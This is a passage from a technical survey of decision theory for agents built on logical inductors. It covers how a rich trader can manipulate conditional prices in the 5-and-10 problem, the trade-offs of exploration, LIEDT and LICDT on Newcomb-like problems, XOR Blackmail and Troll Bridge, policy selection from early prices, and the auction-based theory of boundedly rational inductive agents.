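p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …),

which is infinite, so a trader that manipulates on all those days will lose any fortune. Yet the combined probability of exploring on day n still goes to zero.

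This result is about the limit, and the wait may be extremely long. If the powers of two had a weight of 0.001, that weight would not contribute three expected explorations on those days until k reached about e^3000, a number with more than 1,300 digits. *Musings on Exploration* points out that a smaller exploration probability also makes conditional prices less reliable, because the agent divides by a smaller price.

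### The harm done by bad actions

Exploring means taking actions that seem bad, and most of them seem bad because they are. How much the agent should explore depends on how bad they are. Suppose the toy agent will make a million decisions. Until it recovers from the manipulator, it loses 0.5 a day by taking the 5. It also explores a bad action with probability ε a day, and each time this costs it L. The expected total loss is roughly

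1.5/ε + 1,000,000 × ε × L.

The first term is 0.5 multiplied by the 3/ε days of waiting, and the second is the damage from exploring. The table gives both terms for two exploratory actions: taking the 5 when the 10 is better, which loses 0.5, and an action that destroys as much value as a hundred ten-dollar notes.

| ε | Average days to recover | Loss before recovery | Loss from exploring if L = 0.5 | Loss from exploring if L = 100 |
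|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 15 | 50,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 150 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 100,000 |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 50 | 10,000 |

For the mild loss, the best ε is about 0.0017 and the total is about 1,700. For the harmful action, the best ε is about 0.00012, the total is about 24,500, and recovery takes about as many days. An agent that never explored would lose 500,000 to the manipulator, so exploration is worthwhile in both cases. If L exceeds about 42,000, the agent would do better to accept the worse note forever, even if it were certain that a manipulator controlled its prices.

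No choice of ε helps when an action is fatal to the agent. Suppose the agent is equally likely to explore a fatal action and the 10. To end the manipulator's control, it has to explore the 10 three times before it explores the fatal action once. The chance of this is (1/2)³, or one in eight, whatever ε is, so reducing ε only delays the outcome.

*Density Zero Exploration* acknowledges that an agent must never take an action that destroys all value forever, but that a trader with unlimited patience loses its money only if the agent takes every action infinitely often. *Musings on Exploration* considers this conflict a decisive objection. Its examples of actions that an agent should not explore include launching a nuclear arsenal and flying downward when close to the ground. The conflict also arises outside markets. In environments where destruction is repeatedly possible, an agent that explores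 enough to be optimal in the limit will end up destroyed or incapacitated.

A commenter on that post replied that the agent doesn't have to do most of the exploring itself. Each day's agent is a separate and slightly larger program, and it can learn from the results of simpler agents' exploration. An agent facing a choice it will make only once could simulate smaller agents in the same situation. Only a few agents would then be harmed by exploring, though it would be hard to predict which ones. The post's author answered that the standard design still explores infinitely many times, so learning from others doesn't reduce the number of explorations.

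*Musings on Exploration* also predicts that a capable agent would remove its own exploration rule. A commenter doubted this, because an agent that understood the rule's purpose would see that it needed the rule to evaluate other actions. According to the post, it would be better for an agent to explore only when it expects the information to be worth more than the immediate loss. AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, works this way. An agent built on a logical inductor can't make the comparison in the standard setting, because each day has its own utility and nothing carries over to later days.

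AIXI can also get stuck. If its initial beliefs give a high probability to a world that punishes any departure from one fixed sequence of actions, it will follow that sequence forever, much as the market agent keeps taking the 5. The post's preferred solution is to let the agent defer to a human early on, whenever it suspects that an action is an irreversible trap. Another commenter thought it unrealistic to require that an agent almost certainly survive every trap, and suggested requiring only that it do the best it can given its beliefs.

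### When an explored action differs from a chosen one

Even harmless exploration can mislead the agent, because an action may have different consequences when the agent takes it under the exploration rule than when it takes it for having the highest expected utility. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that is nearly certain to take the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent would therefore associate going right with the other bad effects of the damage, and would avoid the right-hand path for a reason that has nothing to do with the path.

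In the main example, an exploring agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who would not steal. A theft that happens only because the agent is exploring may be impossible to foresee, or may seem too unusual to be worth punishing, so stealing looks profitable when the agent tries it. But if the agent then adopted stealing as its normal behaviour, the interviewer would notice and not hire it.

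Garrabrant constructs a case in which the size of the error is easy to calculate. The agent again takes a 5 or a 10, but its utility now depends mostly on the market's prediction:

U_n = (A_n + 100 × P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000.

An agent that always took the 5 would be predicted to do so with probability close to 1, and would get (5 + 100)/1000, or 0.105. One that always took the 10 would get 10/1000, or 0.010. This is a form of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows exactly as much as the agent, because both use the same prices.

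Suppose the agent takes the 5 on 99% of days and explores the 10 on the remaining 1%. The price of "A_n = 5" is then about 0.99 every day, including exploration days, because the market can't predict which days those are. The agent gets 0.104 when it takes the 5 and 0.109 when it takes the 10, so it concludes that the 10 is better and switches. The price of "A_n = 5" then falls to about 0.01, and the agent gets 0.011 for the 10 and 0.006 for the 5. The 10 is still better by 0.005, so the agent stays with it and gets about a tenth of what it got before.

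The agent's estimates are accurate throughout. On any given day the price is already fixed, and taking the 10 adds 0.005. But the comparison leaves out the effect of taking the 10 regularly, which reduces the prediction bonus by almost 0.1. The agent without exploration could do better here if a rich trader kept it taking the 5, since it would get 0.105 every day.

A predictor powerful enough to foresee exploration would reward the agent on exactly the days when the agent explored the 5 and withhold the reward on the days when it explored the 10. The agent would then learn to take the 5.

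The same error destroys cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Garrabrant considers an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the opponent expects the agent to cooperate with probability p, and cooperates with the same probability, the agent's expected payoff is 3p from cooperating and 1 + 4p from defecting.

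Suppose both begin by cooperating. The opponent can't foresee a defection that comes from exploration, so it cooperates on those days and the agent gets nearly 5 instead of 3. The agent learns to defect. The opponent comes to expect this and defects too, and the agent's payoff falls to about 1. The agent observes the decline but treats the opponent's behaviour as independent of its own choice, because exploring on a given day doesn't change what the opponent does that day.

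*Predictable Exploration* considers solving this by exploring in a way that others can foresee, and finds two difficulties. First, if the inductor can also foresee the exploration, the prices of actions the agent is not about to take are again near zero, so their conditional prices are unreliable. Second, in the prisoner's dilemma, players who can see that the agent is about to cooperate have an incentive to defect, so the agent would probably still learn to defect.

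### Two agents built on a logical inductor

Two standard designs add exploration to a logical inductor. Both explore when the sentence S_n is true, and both take into account whatever they have observed before they choose. They differ in how they evaluate an action a on other days:

- LIEDT, modelled on evidential decision theory, uses E_n(U_n | A_n = a).
- LICDT, modelled on causal decision theory, uses E_n(U_n | A_n = a and S_n), the expected utility given that the agent takes the action while exploring.

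LICDT treats exploration as a randomised trial. In a medical trial, assigning a drug at random breaks the link between taking the drug and being the sort of person who takes it. Similarly, LICDT tries to count only what an action brings about and ignore what choosing it would reveal.

LIEDT takes both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor is no stronger than the agent, although evidential decision theory is usually said to take only one. Let "A_n = 1" mean the agent takes one box, and let the utility be 10 × P_n(A_n = 1), minus 1 if the agent takes one box. An agent that reliably took one box would get about 9, whereas one that reliably took both would get close to 0.

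The proof uses the fact that a logical inductor learns its own prices. Let q be today's price of "A_n = 1". The expected utility of taking one box converges to 10q − 1, and that of taking both boxes converges to 10q. Exploration keeps both estimates well defined. Since the limiting estimate for taking both boxes is higher by 1 whatever q is, LIEDT eventually takes both on every day when it isn't exploring. The usual evidential argument for taking one box is that doing so is evidence of a favorable prediction. But LIEDT already knows the prediction, which is its own price, so its choice gives it no further evidence. If the predictor always knew the choice, taking one box would yield 9 and taking both would yield 0, and both designs would take one box.

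LICDT goes wrong in XOR Blackmail, a problem in which causal decision theory should do well. A disaster that costs the agent 2 occurs with probability 0.01. A researcher can predict both the disaster and the agent's response to a letter asking for a payment of 1. He sends the letter if either the disaster has occurred or the agent will pay, but not both ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or"). Paying does not prevent the disaster.

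An agent whose policy is to refuse gets a letter only when the disaster has occurred, and it loses 0.02 per round on average. An agent whose policy is to pay gets a letter in the 99% of rounds without a disaster, and it loses 1.01 per round on average, 0.99 in payments and 0.02 to disasters. The disaster is equally common under both policies, so the agent should refuse.

Nevertheless, LICDT learns to pay. When it gets a letter and explores paying, there has been no disaster, so it loses only the payment of 1. When it gets a letter and explores refusing, the disaster has occurred, so it loses 2. LICDT correctly predicts both results, so it pays whenever it gets a letter and isn't exploring.

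The randomised trial fails here because the researcher can foresee the exploration, so his letters depend on the agent's random choices as well as its deliberate ones. Among the rounds with a letter, disaster occurs exactly when the agent refuses, and LICDT cannot distinguish this correlation from a causal effect. More generally, an agent that learns from exploration will treat something as a consequence of its actions if that thing predicts them better than the agent can.

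### Refusing for a bad reason

Either design may still refuse the blackmailer if it explores by acting against its own confident predictions and the disaster is much rarer than ε. Suppose ε = 0.01, the disaster occurs once in a million rounds, and the agent pays in at least one round in a hundred. The researcher then sends about 10,000 letters that lead to payment for each letter that the agent refuses. After enough rounds, the agent learns to assign a probability of about 99.99% to paying when it receives a letter.

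That is above 1 − ε, or 99%, so the exploration rule makes the agent refuse. But if it refuses, the researcher sends a letter only when there is a disaster, which contradicts the assumption that the agent pays in one round out of a hundred. The agent must therefore pay less often. In most rounds, the researcher simulates the agent, finds that it would refuse, and sends nothing.

The agent gets a good result, but it refuses only because it is too confident that it will pay. The same mechanism can make an agent lose a prize. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent will see the money and still leave the smaller prize. If the agent saw the large box full infinitely often, it would become almost certain that it takes only that box whenever it is full. The exploration rule doesn't allow that much certainty. The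 agent therefore sees the large box full only finitely many times. After that the box is always empty, because the predictor keeps predicting that the exploration rule would make the agent take both. Other methods of exploration do only slightly better in such cases.

### When the two designs should agree

LIEDT and LICDT often behave alike. If LIEDT settles on one action, it takes the others only while exploring, so its estimates for those are the same as LICDT's. Their estimates can differ only for the favoured action, and only if its utility depends on whether the agent is exploring or choosing deliberately. Such an environment responds to the agent's reasons as well as its actions, and could be set up to punish one particular decision theory.

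This suggests defining a fair decision problem by two conditions. First, any two agents whose action probabilities converge to the same values must, in the limit, expect the same utility from each action. Second, an action's expected utility must be the same in the limit whether or not the agent is exploring. A fair problem is continuous if a small change in the limiting action probabilities produces only a small change in those expected utilities. A continuous fair problem has at least one equilibrium, which is a set of action probabilities that is a best response to the utilities it produces.

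It is still only a conjecture that LIEDT and LICDT can reach the same equilibria, even for the narrower class of problems in which the payoff depends only on the action taken and on the probabilities that the agent's own inductor gives to its actions. Under this conjecture, if LIEDT can converge to an equilibrium with one logical inductor, then LICDT can converge to it with some logical inductor, and vice versa. With any particular inductor, they might still reach different equilibria or fail to converge.

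The class excludes XOR Blackmail, where the payoff also depends on the disaster. It includes Garrabrant's example, in which utility depends only on the note taken and the price of "A_n = 5". LIEDT and LICDT agree in that example. Both take the 10 and give up about nine tenths of the utility they could have had.

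## Other contracts and earlier prices

Forced exploration leaves the market as it is, but some remedies replace the conditional contract with another kind of bet, and others have the agent consult prices from an earlier day. Most of these were meant to solve different problems in decision theory, so they may solve those problems without stopping a rich trader.

### A sure loss from mismatched expectations

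An agent can evaluate an action by its counterfactual expectation instead of its conditional price. The counterfactual expectation is the utility the agent thinks it would get if it took the action, whether it calculates this using causal decision theory or some other method. Demski argues in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that counterfactual expectations should still equal conditional ones, because otherwise a bookmaker can make a certain profit from the agent.

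Consider a small version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. Just before choosing, the agent thinks it equally likely that it will take one box or both. Conditional on taking one box, it expects $10. But if it treats the contents as fixed, its counterfactual expectation is $5 for one box and $6 for both. The bookmaker offers it two trades:

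1. Before the choice, the bookmaker sells the agent a contract for $2. If the agent takes one box, the contract pays its winnings minus $5, and otherwise it pays nothing. The agent values the contract at 0.5 × (10 − 5), or $2.50, so it buys.
2. During the choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for $1. When the agent considers taking one box, it expects winnings of $5, so the contract looks worthless. When it considers taking both, the contract pays nothing. It sells in either case.

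The agent loses $1 whatever it does, although the bookmaker knows nothing that the agent doesn't. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) makes a related argument, describing a single choice in which following causal decision theory loses money in expectation, and extending it to a series of bets over time that guarantees a loss.

The argument only works if the agent gives the action some probability. An agent that is certain it will take both boxes won't pay anything for a contract on taking one. Demski replied that real agents are seldom certain what they will choose, and that a theory of rational choice should also give good advice to agents that are unsure. One commenter objected that forced exploration may be the only source of the uncertainty. The contract then has value only because exploration might override the agent's choice, and an agent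 that takes this into account avoids a sure loss. Demski accepted this but maintained that causal decision theory would still recommend the losing trades.

For a manipulated market, the size of the loss matters too. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the contract is worth p × (10 − 10p) to it before the choice. That is $2.50 when p is one half, but only about 10 cents when p is 0.01 and 1 cent when p is 0.001. When a rich trader keeps the agent from taking the 10, the probability that the agent takes it goes to zero. A bookmaker's possible profits may then add up to a finite amount, and Garrabrant and colleagues' criterion permits finite losses. The sure-loss argument is therefore a weak objection to the error the manipulator causes.

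### Troll Bridge

The simplest way to make the two kinds of expectation agree is to use the conditional one, as LIEDT does. Demski rejects this because of a problem called Troll Bridge. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, gives a version for logical inductors and credits the ideas mainly to his colleague Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay. Staying has a utility of 5. Crossing has a utility of 10, or 0 if a troll blows up the bridge, which the troll does only if the agent crosses because of its exploration rule.

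The agent should cross, since a deliberate crossing is safe. But let τ be the statement "if the agent crosses, its utility is 0". The following argument shows that the agent's axioms prove τ:

1. Suppose the deductive process has proved τ by the day of the decision.
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway. Either crossing had the higher conditional expected utility, or the agent was exploring.
3. Because τ has a proof, the market's expected utility for crossing is close to 0, which is less than 5. So the agent must have been exploring.
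4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent's utility is 0.
5. It follows that if τ has a proof, τ is true.
6. The axioms are strong enough to establish step 5, so by Löb's theorem they also prove τ.

Once this proof appears, the agent crosses only when it explores, and the troll blows up the bridge each time it does. These outcomes match the proof, so exploration supports the bad forecast instead of correcting it as it does in the 5-and-10 problem.

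The failure doesn't depend on how wealth is distributed at the start. Paul Christiano, another researcher, doubted the argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial wealth wanted the agent to cross. Demski replied that the proof would wipe out the trader if the inductor becomes certain of a statement as soon as it is proved. He expected much the same from an inductor that becomes confident quickly rather than certain at once, although he saw how the difference might block the argument. He had not checked his proof sketch in detail.

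Commenters on Garrabrant's original example noted that an inductor would take the 10 if it gave exact prices to everything already proved. Troll Bridge also casts doubt on this answer, because following proofs this strictly keeps the agent off the bridge.

Demski proposes making the counterfactual and conditional expectations agree in fact without defining one in terms of the other. Suppose the agent acts on a counterfactual expectation of 10 for crossing, and a proof of τ wouldn't necessarily lower it. Then step 3 fails, because the agent might cross deliberately even if τ had a proof. The axioms no longer prove τ, so the conditional expectation can stay at 10 as well. The two expectations then never differ, so the bookmaker has nothing to exploit. Demski says that he has not yet constructed a market that produces such expectations.

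### Contracts that stay on the market

One possibility is to add sentences of the form C(φ | ψ) to the market's language, meaning that φ would be true if ψ were. The only rule is that if C(φ | ψ) and ψ are both true, so is φ. Taking an action therefore tests the sentences about what that action would lead to, while sentences about the other actions remain open. Traders get no refund on their shares in those open sentences and can keep buying and selling them after the choice.

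Demski tests this idea on the small Newcomb problem, repeated many times. Most of the wealth belongs to "physical" traders, who treat the contents of the boxes as fixed. A few "logical" traders expect $10 from taking one box and $1 from taking both, and they are right about whichever action the agent takes. When the market gives each choice a probability of one half, the physical traders price the one-box contract at $5 and the two-box contract at $6. Suppose a logical trader buys the first contract and sells the second.

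| Agent takes | One-box contract, bought at $5 | Two-box contract, sold at $6 | Trader's gain if both contracts stand | Trader's gain if the contract on the untaken action is void |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Rises to $10 | Rises to $11 | $0 | $5 |
| Both boxes | Falls to $0 | Falls to $1 | $0 | $5 |

If the agent takes one box and gets $10, the physical traders conclude that the opaque box was full and that taking both would have paid $11. They set the price of the two-box contract to match, so the logical trader loses on that contract what it gained on the other. Trading only one of the contracts doesn't help, because each contract's average price after the choice equals its price before, as long as the market has the right probability for each action. Demski calls the physical traders' control of the market pathological, but leaves open whether a cleverer strategy could end it.

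With refunds, the logical trader would gain $5 whatever the agent did. Voiding bets on untaken actions therefore allows the better theory to win in this example, though it also lets a manipulator misprice the 10 for free.

A commenter asked why beliefs formed after taking one box should determine what a bet on taking both boxes pays. Demski replied that a share is worth whatever its holder can sell it for the next day. Shares in a sentence that the axioms never decide already work like this, since a trader can profit from them only by reselling.

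The commenter then asked who sets the resale price. Two traders could disagree forever about an untaken action, and any price between their valuations would be consistent with both. If the physical traders had to sell, the only buyers might be logical traders offering much less. Demski answered that a market maker sets the price so that buying and selling balance. Traders are paid at the next day's price and can then buy their positions back. If both groups stayed out of the market, the other traders would determine the price.

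The commenter pointed out that this makes the price depend on trading style as well as on beliefs. Traders whose orders change sharply at one price and hardly at all elsewhere can allow the market to balance at a wide range of prices. A trader's starting wealth is supposed to represent confidence in its predictions, but it's unclear what confidence in its trading style would mean.

Contracts that stay on the market don't stop the manipulator in the 5-and-10 problem. In the toy market, the price of the bet on the 10 was 0.108. If the agent takes the 5, no fact contradicts the manipulator, so the price is the same the next day. If the manipulator lowers its own belief from 0.1 to 0.05, the price falls to about 0.055, and traders who bought at 0.108 lose about half of what they paid, even though they were right.

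The stricter 2016 budget rule, which counts an open bet at its worst possible value until the facts settle it, doesn't stop the manipulator either. Suppose the other traders have $1 between them and buy at 10 cents a share. They can buy ten shares, and the seller could lose 90 cents on each, so a manipulator with $9 can sell them all ten. These bets never settle, so the money on both sides stays tied up and the other traders have none left to challenge the price.

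Like AIXI, Demski's agent explores when the information seems worth what it gives up to get it, rather than being forced to explore. He hopes to show that such an agent explores enough unless it believes there are traps. But these beliefs also come from the market, so a rich trader could make the 10 look too dangerous to try.

### Contracts that cannot be split

Demski prefers a conditional bet that is a single, indivisible contract. An ordinary conditional contract combines two trades, one in "φ and ψ" and one in ψ. In Troll Bridge, a proof of τ refutes "the agent crosses and its utility is 10". The price of that sentence goes to zero even if the agent never crosses, because anyone could profit by selling it. If the price of crossing stays positive, the ratio of the two prices also goes to zero.

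With an indivisible contract, nobody can trade the two parts separately. Suppose the contract's price is 90 cents. It pays $1 if the agent crosses and gets 10, pays nothing if the agent crosses and gets less, and returns the stake if the agent stays. A trader that trusts the proof can sell at 90 cents, but it profits only if the agent crosses and the bridge blows up. If the agent stays, it breaks even, and if the agent crosses safely, it loses 10 cents. The trader therefore can't be sure of a profit from the proof alone, so the price needn't fall. If the price stays high, the agent crosses deliberately and gets 10.

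Demski admits that this sounds like "a huge hack". It still needs a chicken rule, because the contract has no useful price if the agent is certain to stay.

An indivisible contract arguably makes a manipulated market worse. It is still void if the agent takes the 5, and it removes the protection that exact pricing of proved statements could provide. A proof that the 10 is worth 1 would leave the manipulator's price at 0.108.

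The commenter also objected that the troll could adapt to whatever system of reasoning, X, the agent gets its counterfactual expectations from. A troll that blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent could make the same proof work inside X. Demski answered that the proof fails if X is weak enough, and that he intends X to be very weak. But the problem would return if the market came to trust a logic like Peano arithmetic when pricing these contracts, and he conceded that the wrong initial distribution of wealth could bring this about.

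Demski wants only to make crossing permissible for a rational agent. The commenter thought this was not enough, because an agent could also start out believing that crossing is bad and never learn otherwise. Demski expects that an agent facing the choice repeatedly will test such a belief if it values later rewards and doesn't fear a trap.

### Giving traders the action as an input

Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, avoids conditional contracts altogether. ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor.) Each trader receives a possible action as an input and may place different orders for different inputs. The agent makes its decision as follows:

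1. For each available action, it gives that action to all the traders and computes the prices that result.
2. It calculates the expected utility of the action from those prices.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected utility.

To calculate how much each trader can bet, the scheme counts only the orders from earlier days that the trader placed when given the action the agent took. If the agent took the 5 yesterday, a trader's prediction for the 5 affects its wealth, but its prediction for the 10 doesn't. Benson-Tilsen notes that the prices for the actions taken form a logical inductor, even against traders that know those actions.

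The agent no longer divides by the price of an action, so its estimates don't become unreliable just because that price is small. But a rich trader can mislead it just as easily. The manipulator predicts a utility of 0.5 for taking the 5 and close to 0 for taking the 10. The agent takes the 5, and the manipulator's record is perfect. A trader that correctly predicts a utility of 1 for taking the 10 has the same record, so the two traders' starting wealth determines which one the agent follows.

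The scheme even removes a small source of profit that the other traders had in the original market, the price gap between "A_n = 10" and the equivalent "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1", because orders placed for the 10 never count while the agent takes the 5. Benson-Tilsen presents the scheme as a baseline and says it "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals". If exploration made the agent take the 10, the manipulator would lose wealth as before, but the new inputs alone don't cause that loss.

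### A fact the agent would do better to ignore

Some problems would remain even if every price were right. Garrabrant's second obstacle for agents built on logical inductors is a case in which the agent does badly because it knows too much. Each day has a random bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent learns b before it takes a 5 or a 10. A much more powerful predictor, with prices Q, doesn't know b but can work out what the agent would do for either value. The utility is

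U = (A + b × 100 × Q(A = 5 | b = 0)) / 1000.

When b is 1, the agent gets a large bonus if the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 had b been 0. When b is 0, there is no bonus.

| Policy | Utility if b = 0 | Utility if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Always take the 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Take the 5 if b = 0 and the 10 if b = 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |

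The agent learns to take the 10 every time. When b is 0, it can't get the bonus, and taking the 10 earns 0.005 more than the alternative. When b is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done if b had been 0. Its present choice can't change that, so taking the 10 again earns 0.005 more. Each choice is the better one given what the agent knows, but together they earn less than a fifth of what the best policy earns.

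Exploration doesn't help, even though this predictor can foresee it. If the agent didn't know b, taking the 5 while exploring would earn the bonus half the time, and the agent would learn to take it. But once the agent knows b, taking the 5 on days when b is 0 earns nothing extra, and taking it on days when b is 1 doesn't affect the prediction.

Garrabrant compares the problem to keeping secrets. People may accept a small social disadvantage to behave the same way with or without a secret, so that their behaviour doesn't reveal whether they have one. Poker players face the same problem. An agent that expects such a situation would also want to commit to the third policy before learning b. It would therefore want to replace its own decision procedure, which Garrabrant considers a bad sign for any decision theory.

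Updateless decision theory solves the ordinary version of this problem. It chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation, using the beliefs the agent had before it observed anything. Under those beliefs, the third policy is worth 0.0575 and is clearly the best. An agent that starts with a fixed prior probability distribution and updates it on evidence can do this easily by going back to its prior. A logical inductor also changes its beliefs by computing for longer, and has no such prior.

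One attempt to supply a prior used universal inductors, which assign probabilities to infinite strings of bits without assuming any particular axioms. Each string describes a complete world. The agent would consider every policy for responding to facts it might later prove, and choose the one with the highest expected utility over all worlds.

This attempt failed because a universal inductor is uncertain about which theory is true, but much less uncertain about the results of computations. Suppose a digit of π replaces the random bit. A short program generates all the digits of π, so a powerful universal inductor gives that string a high probability. A string that matches π for a million digits and then differs needs a more complicated description, so it gets a much lower probability. The inductor therefore gives very little probability to the world in which the digit is different, and the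 agent can't weigh what it would do there.

### Choosing a policy from early prices

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* gets around the missing prior by using the logical inductor at an early stage. On day n, the agent looks at the prices from a much earlier day f(n), which might be log n. It considers a set of policies, each of which is a program that takes today's prices P_n as input and outputs an action. It then chooses

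the policy p with the highest E_f(n)(U | policy = p),

and runs that policy on today's prices. The early market decides how to use what the later market knows.

In the hidden-bit problem, market prices on day f(n) don't yet reveal b. If those prices are accurate estimates, they give the third policy an expected utility of 0.0575, and the agent chooses it. Under that policy, the agent reads b from today's prices and takes the 5 or the 10 accordingly.

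Demski applies the method to a related problem, counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for a payment. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent a large reward, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. The coin can be a mathematical fact, such as whether a remote digit of π is even. If the early market can't compute the digit, the agent adopts the policy of paying, because the possible reward is larger than the payment.

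Unlike LICDT, the method also gets XOR Blackmail right. The agent chooses how to respond before it knows whether a letter will arrive. At that stage the disaster is equally likely under every policy, so the agent refuses to pay.

The set of policies has to grow over time so that it eventually includes the best one. If it grew too quickly, it could contain many policies whose values the early market had badly misjudged, and the agent would tend to choose one that the market had overestimated. Demski therefore adds policies slowly enough for traders to identify the top-rated ones and profit by betting against them if they are systematically overpriced.

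Even at a suitable early stage, market prices may already reflect too much information. In one of Demski's examples, a designer creates an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to not existing. If it chooses a policy before it knows that it exists, it will choose to plant. But if the market's axioms already describe the agent, or if sensory data arrive early, the agent can infer that it exists and has no reason to plant.

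Troll Bridge remains unsolved for a different reason. The prices in an early enough market don't yet reflect the proof that crossing leads to an explosion, but f(n) keeps growing, so the agent will eventually consult a market whose prices do. Demski describes policy selection as a "dirty trick" that solves many problems without explaining them.

### What early prices cost

Early prices depend more on the traders' starting wealth than on their track records, because few bets have been settled. If the agent takes the base-2 logarithm of the current day and rounds down, it uses the prices from day 20 for over a million decisions, from day 1,048,576 to day 2,097,151.

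In the toy market, the manipulator loses control after three settled successes of the 10. If the agent explores the 10 with probability 0.01 a day, the chance of three by day 20 is only about one in a thousand. The manipulator would therefore almost certainly control all of those million decisions. Further explorations would continue to correct the current prices, but the agent wouldn't use them to choose its policy until much later.

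Suppose the market first ranks the 10 correctly on day 300, which is how long three explorations take on average. The table shows when the agent first uses that day's prices and how much utility it loses before then, at 0.5 a day.

| Prices consulted on day n | First day on which the agent uses the prices of day 300 | Approximate loss before then |
|---|---|---|
| Day n | 300 | 150 |
| Day √n | 90,000 | 45,000 |
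| Day log₂ n | 2 × 10^90 | 10^90 |

The agent still takes the 10 in the limit, as Demski claims, but only because it explores. Without exploration, it would never try the policies that the early market rated badly, and bets on them would be void. A faster-growing function f would shorten the delay, but it would also make the agent more likely to know facts it would do better to ignore.

Demski's post gives no principled way to choose f. In the comments, Richard Ngo suggested using an even earlier market, from day f(f(n)), to decide how to use the market of day f(n). In the example above, the earlier market would be that of day 4. Demski replied that it would be better to respect human intuitions about which facts to ignore. An AI system that ignores too much could hand control to entities that people don't think exist, and one that ignores too little could miss opportunities to cooperate.

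Martín Soto, another commenter, argued that extra levels can't remove the trade-off. They may give more protection against learning harmful facts, but they also rely more on a market that has very little information. In his view, an early market is chaotic because it has taken in too little information, and a later one has taken in more than it should. No general rule can find the right point between them unless the designer already knows which facts matter or happens to start with the right prior. For a logical inductor, this would mean giving most of the initial wealth to traders that would have deserved it anyway.

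## Auctions in which hypotheses pay for their promises

The manipulator controls a conditional market because it loses nothing on its bets against the 10 while the agent takes the 5. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) replaces the market with an auction for the right to choose the agent's action. The winning program pays its bid and receives the reward from its action. Programs cannot bet against an action in this auction. To keep the agent on the 5, a program must outbid every program that bids for the 10, and then pay its bid.

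The theory consists of a criterion for rational choice, which doesn't involve auctions, and an auction algorithm that meets it. An agent that meets the criterion is called a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA).

### Promises, estimates and tests

In each round t, the agent takes one of finitely many options and gets a reward r_t between 0 and 1. It also estimates this reward as e_t. The theory doesn't define rewards for the options the agent didn't take, so there is no need to compare the agent's reward with hypothetical rewards.

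A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and attaches a number h_t to it, called its promise. The criterion measures the agent against a chosen set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit.

One condition is that the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

lim sup (1/T) × Σ_{t ≤ T} (e_t − r_t) ≤ 0 as T → ∞.

This condition is weak by itself. An agent that always estimated 0 would satisfy it whatever it chose.

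The other condition is called coverage. A hypothesis outpromises the agent in round t if h_t is greater than e_t. The agent tests a hypothesis by taking the option it recommends. If M is the set of test rounds, the record of the hypothesis after T rounds is

record_T = Σ_{t ∈ M, t ≤ T} (r_t − h_t).

The agent covers the hypothesis if the hypothesis outpromises it in only finitely many rounds, or if the record goes to minus infinity over the rounds in which the hypothesis outpromises the agent. So the agent may keep rejecting higher promises only if tests keep showing that the hypothesis delivers less than it promises.

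A BRIA doesn't overestimate and covers every hypothesis in the set. Coverage raises its estimates to the level of any promise that a hypothesis reliably keeps, and since it doesn't overestimate, its actual rewards must rise to those estimates too.

In the 5-and-10 problem, consider a hypothesis that always recommends the 10 and promises a reward of 0.9. Every test gives a reward of 1, which adds 0.1 to the hypothesis's record. Because the record can't go to minus infinity, the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimates are at least 0.9, so its average reward must be at least 0.9 in the limit. Since the 5 gives a reward of only 0.5, the agent has to take the 10 in at least 80% of rounds in the limit. A hypothesis that promises the full reward of 1 raises this share to 100%, although the agent may still take the 5 in a vanishing share of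 rounds.

Without promises, an agent that follows whichever hypothesis has earned the highest average reward can be misled by biased testing, as Oesterheld and colleagues show. Suppose the agent picks one of two numbers and receives that number as its reward. The options alternate between {0.2, 0.4} and {0.6, 0.9}. One hypothesis always recommends the larger number, and the other recommends the smaller number whenever both exceed 0.5. If the agent happens to test the better hypothesis only on the low-reward rounds and the worse one only on the high-reward rounds, their averages are 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent follows the worse one. Promises correct for this because the better hypothesis can promise 0.4 in low-reward rounds and 0.9 in high-reward rounds, and it keeps its promise whenever the agent tests it.

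### The auction

The algorithm gives every hypothesis a wealth, starting at zero, and repeats the following steps in each round:

1. Each hypothesis bids its promise, or its whole wealth if it has less than that.
2. The agent takes the option recommended by the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

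If hypothesis i wins round t, its wealth changes as follows:

w_{t+1}(i) = w_t(i) + A(t, i) + r_t − bid.

The wealth of the others changes only by their allowances. A suitable allowance in round n for the ith hypothesis on the list is

A(n, i) = 1/(n·i²).

The sum over all rounds is infinite for every hypothesis, but the amount that all hypotheses together receive in round n is only about 1.64/n, which shrinks to zero. (To keep the computation finite, the algorithm can give an allowance in round n only to the hypotheses numbered below n.)

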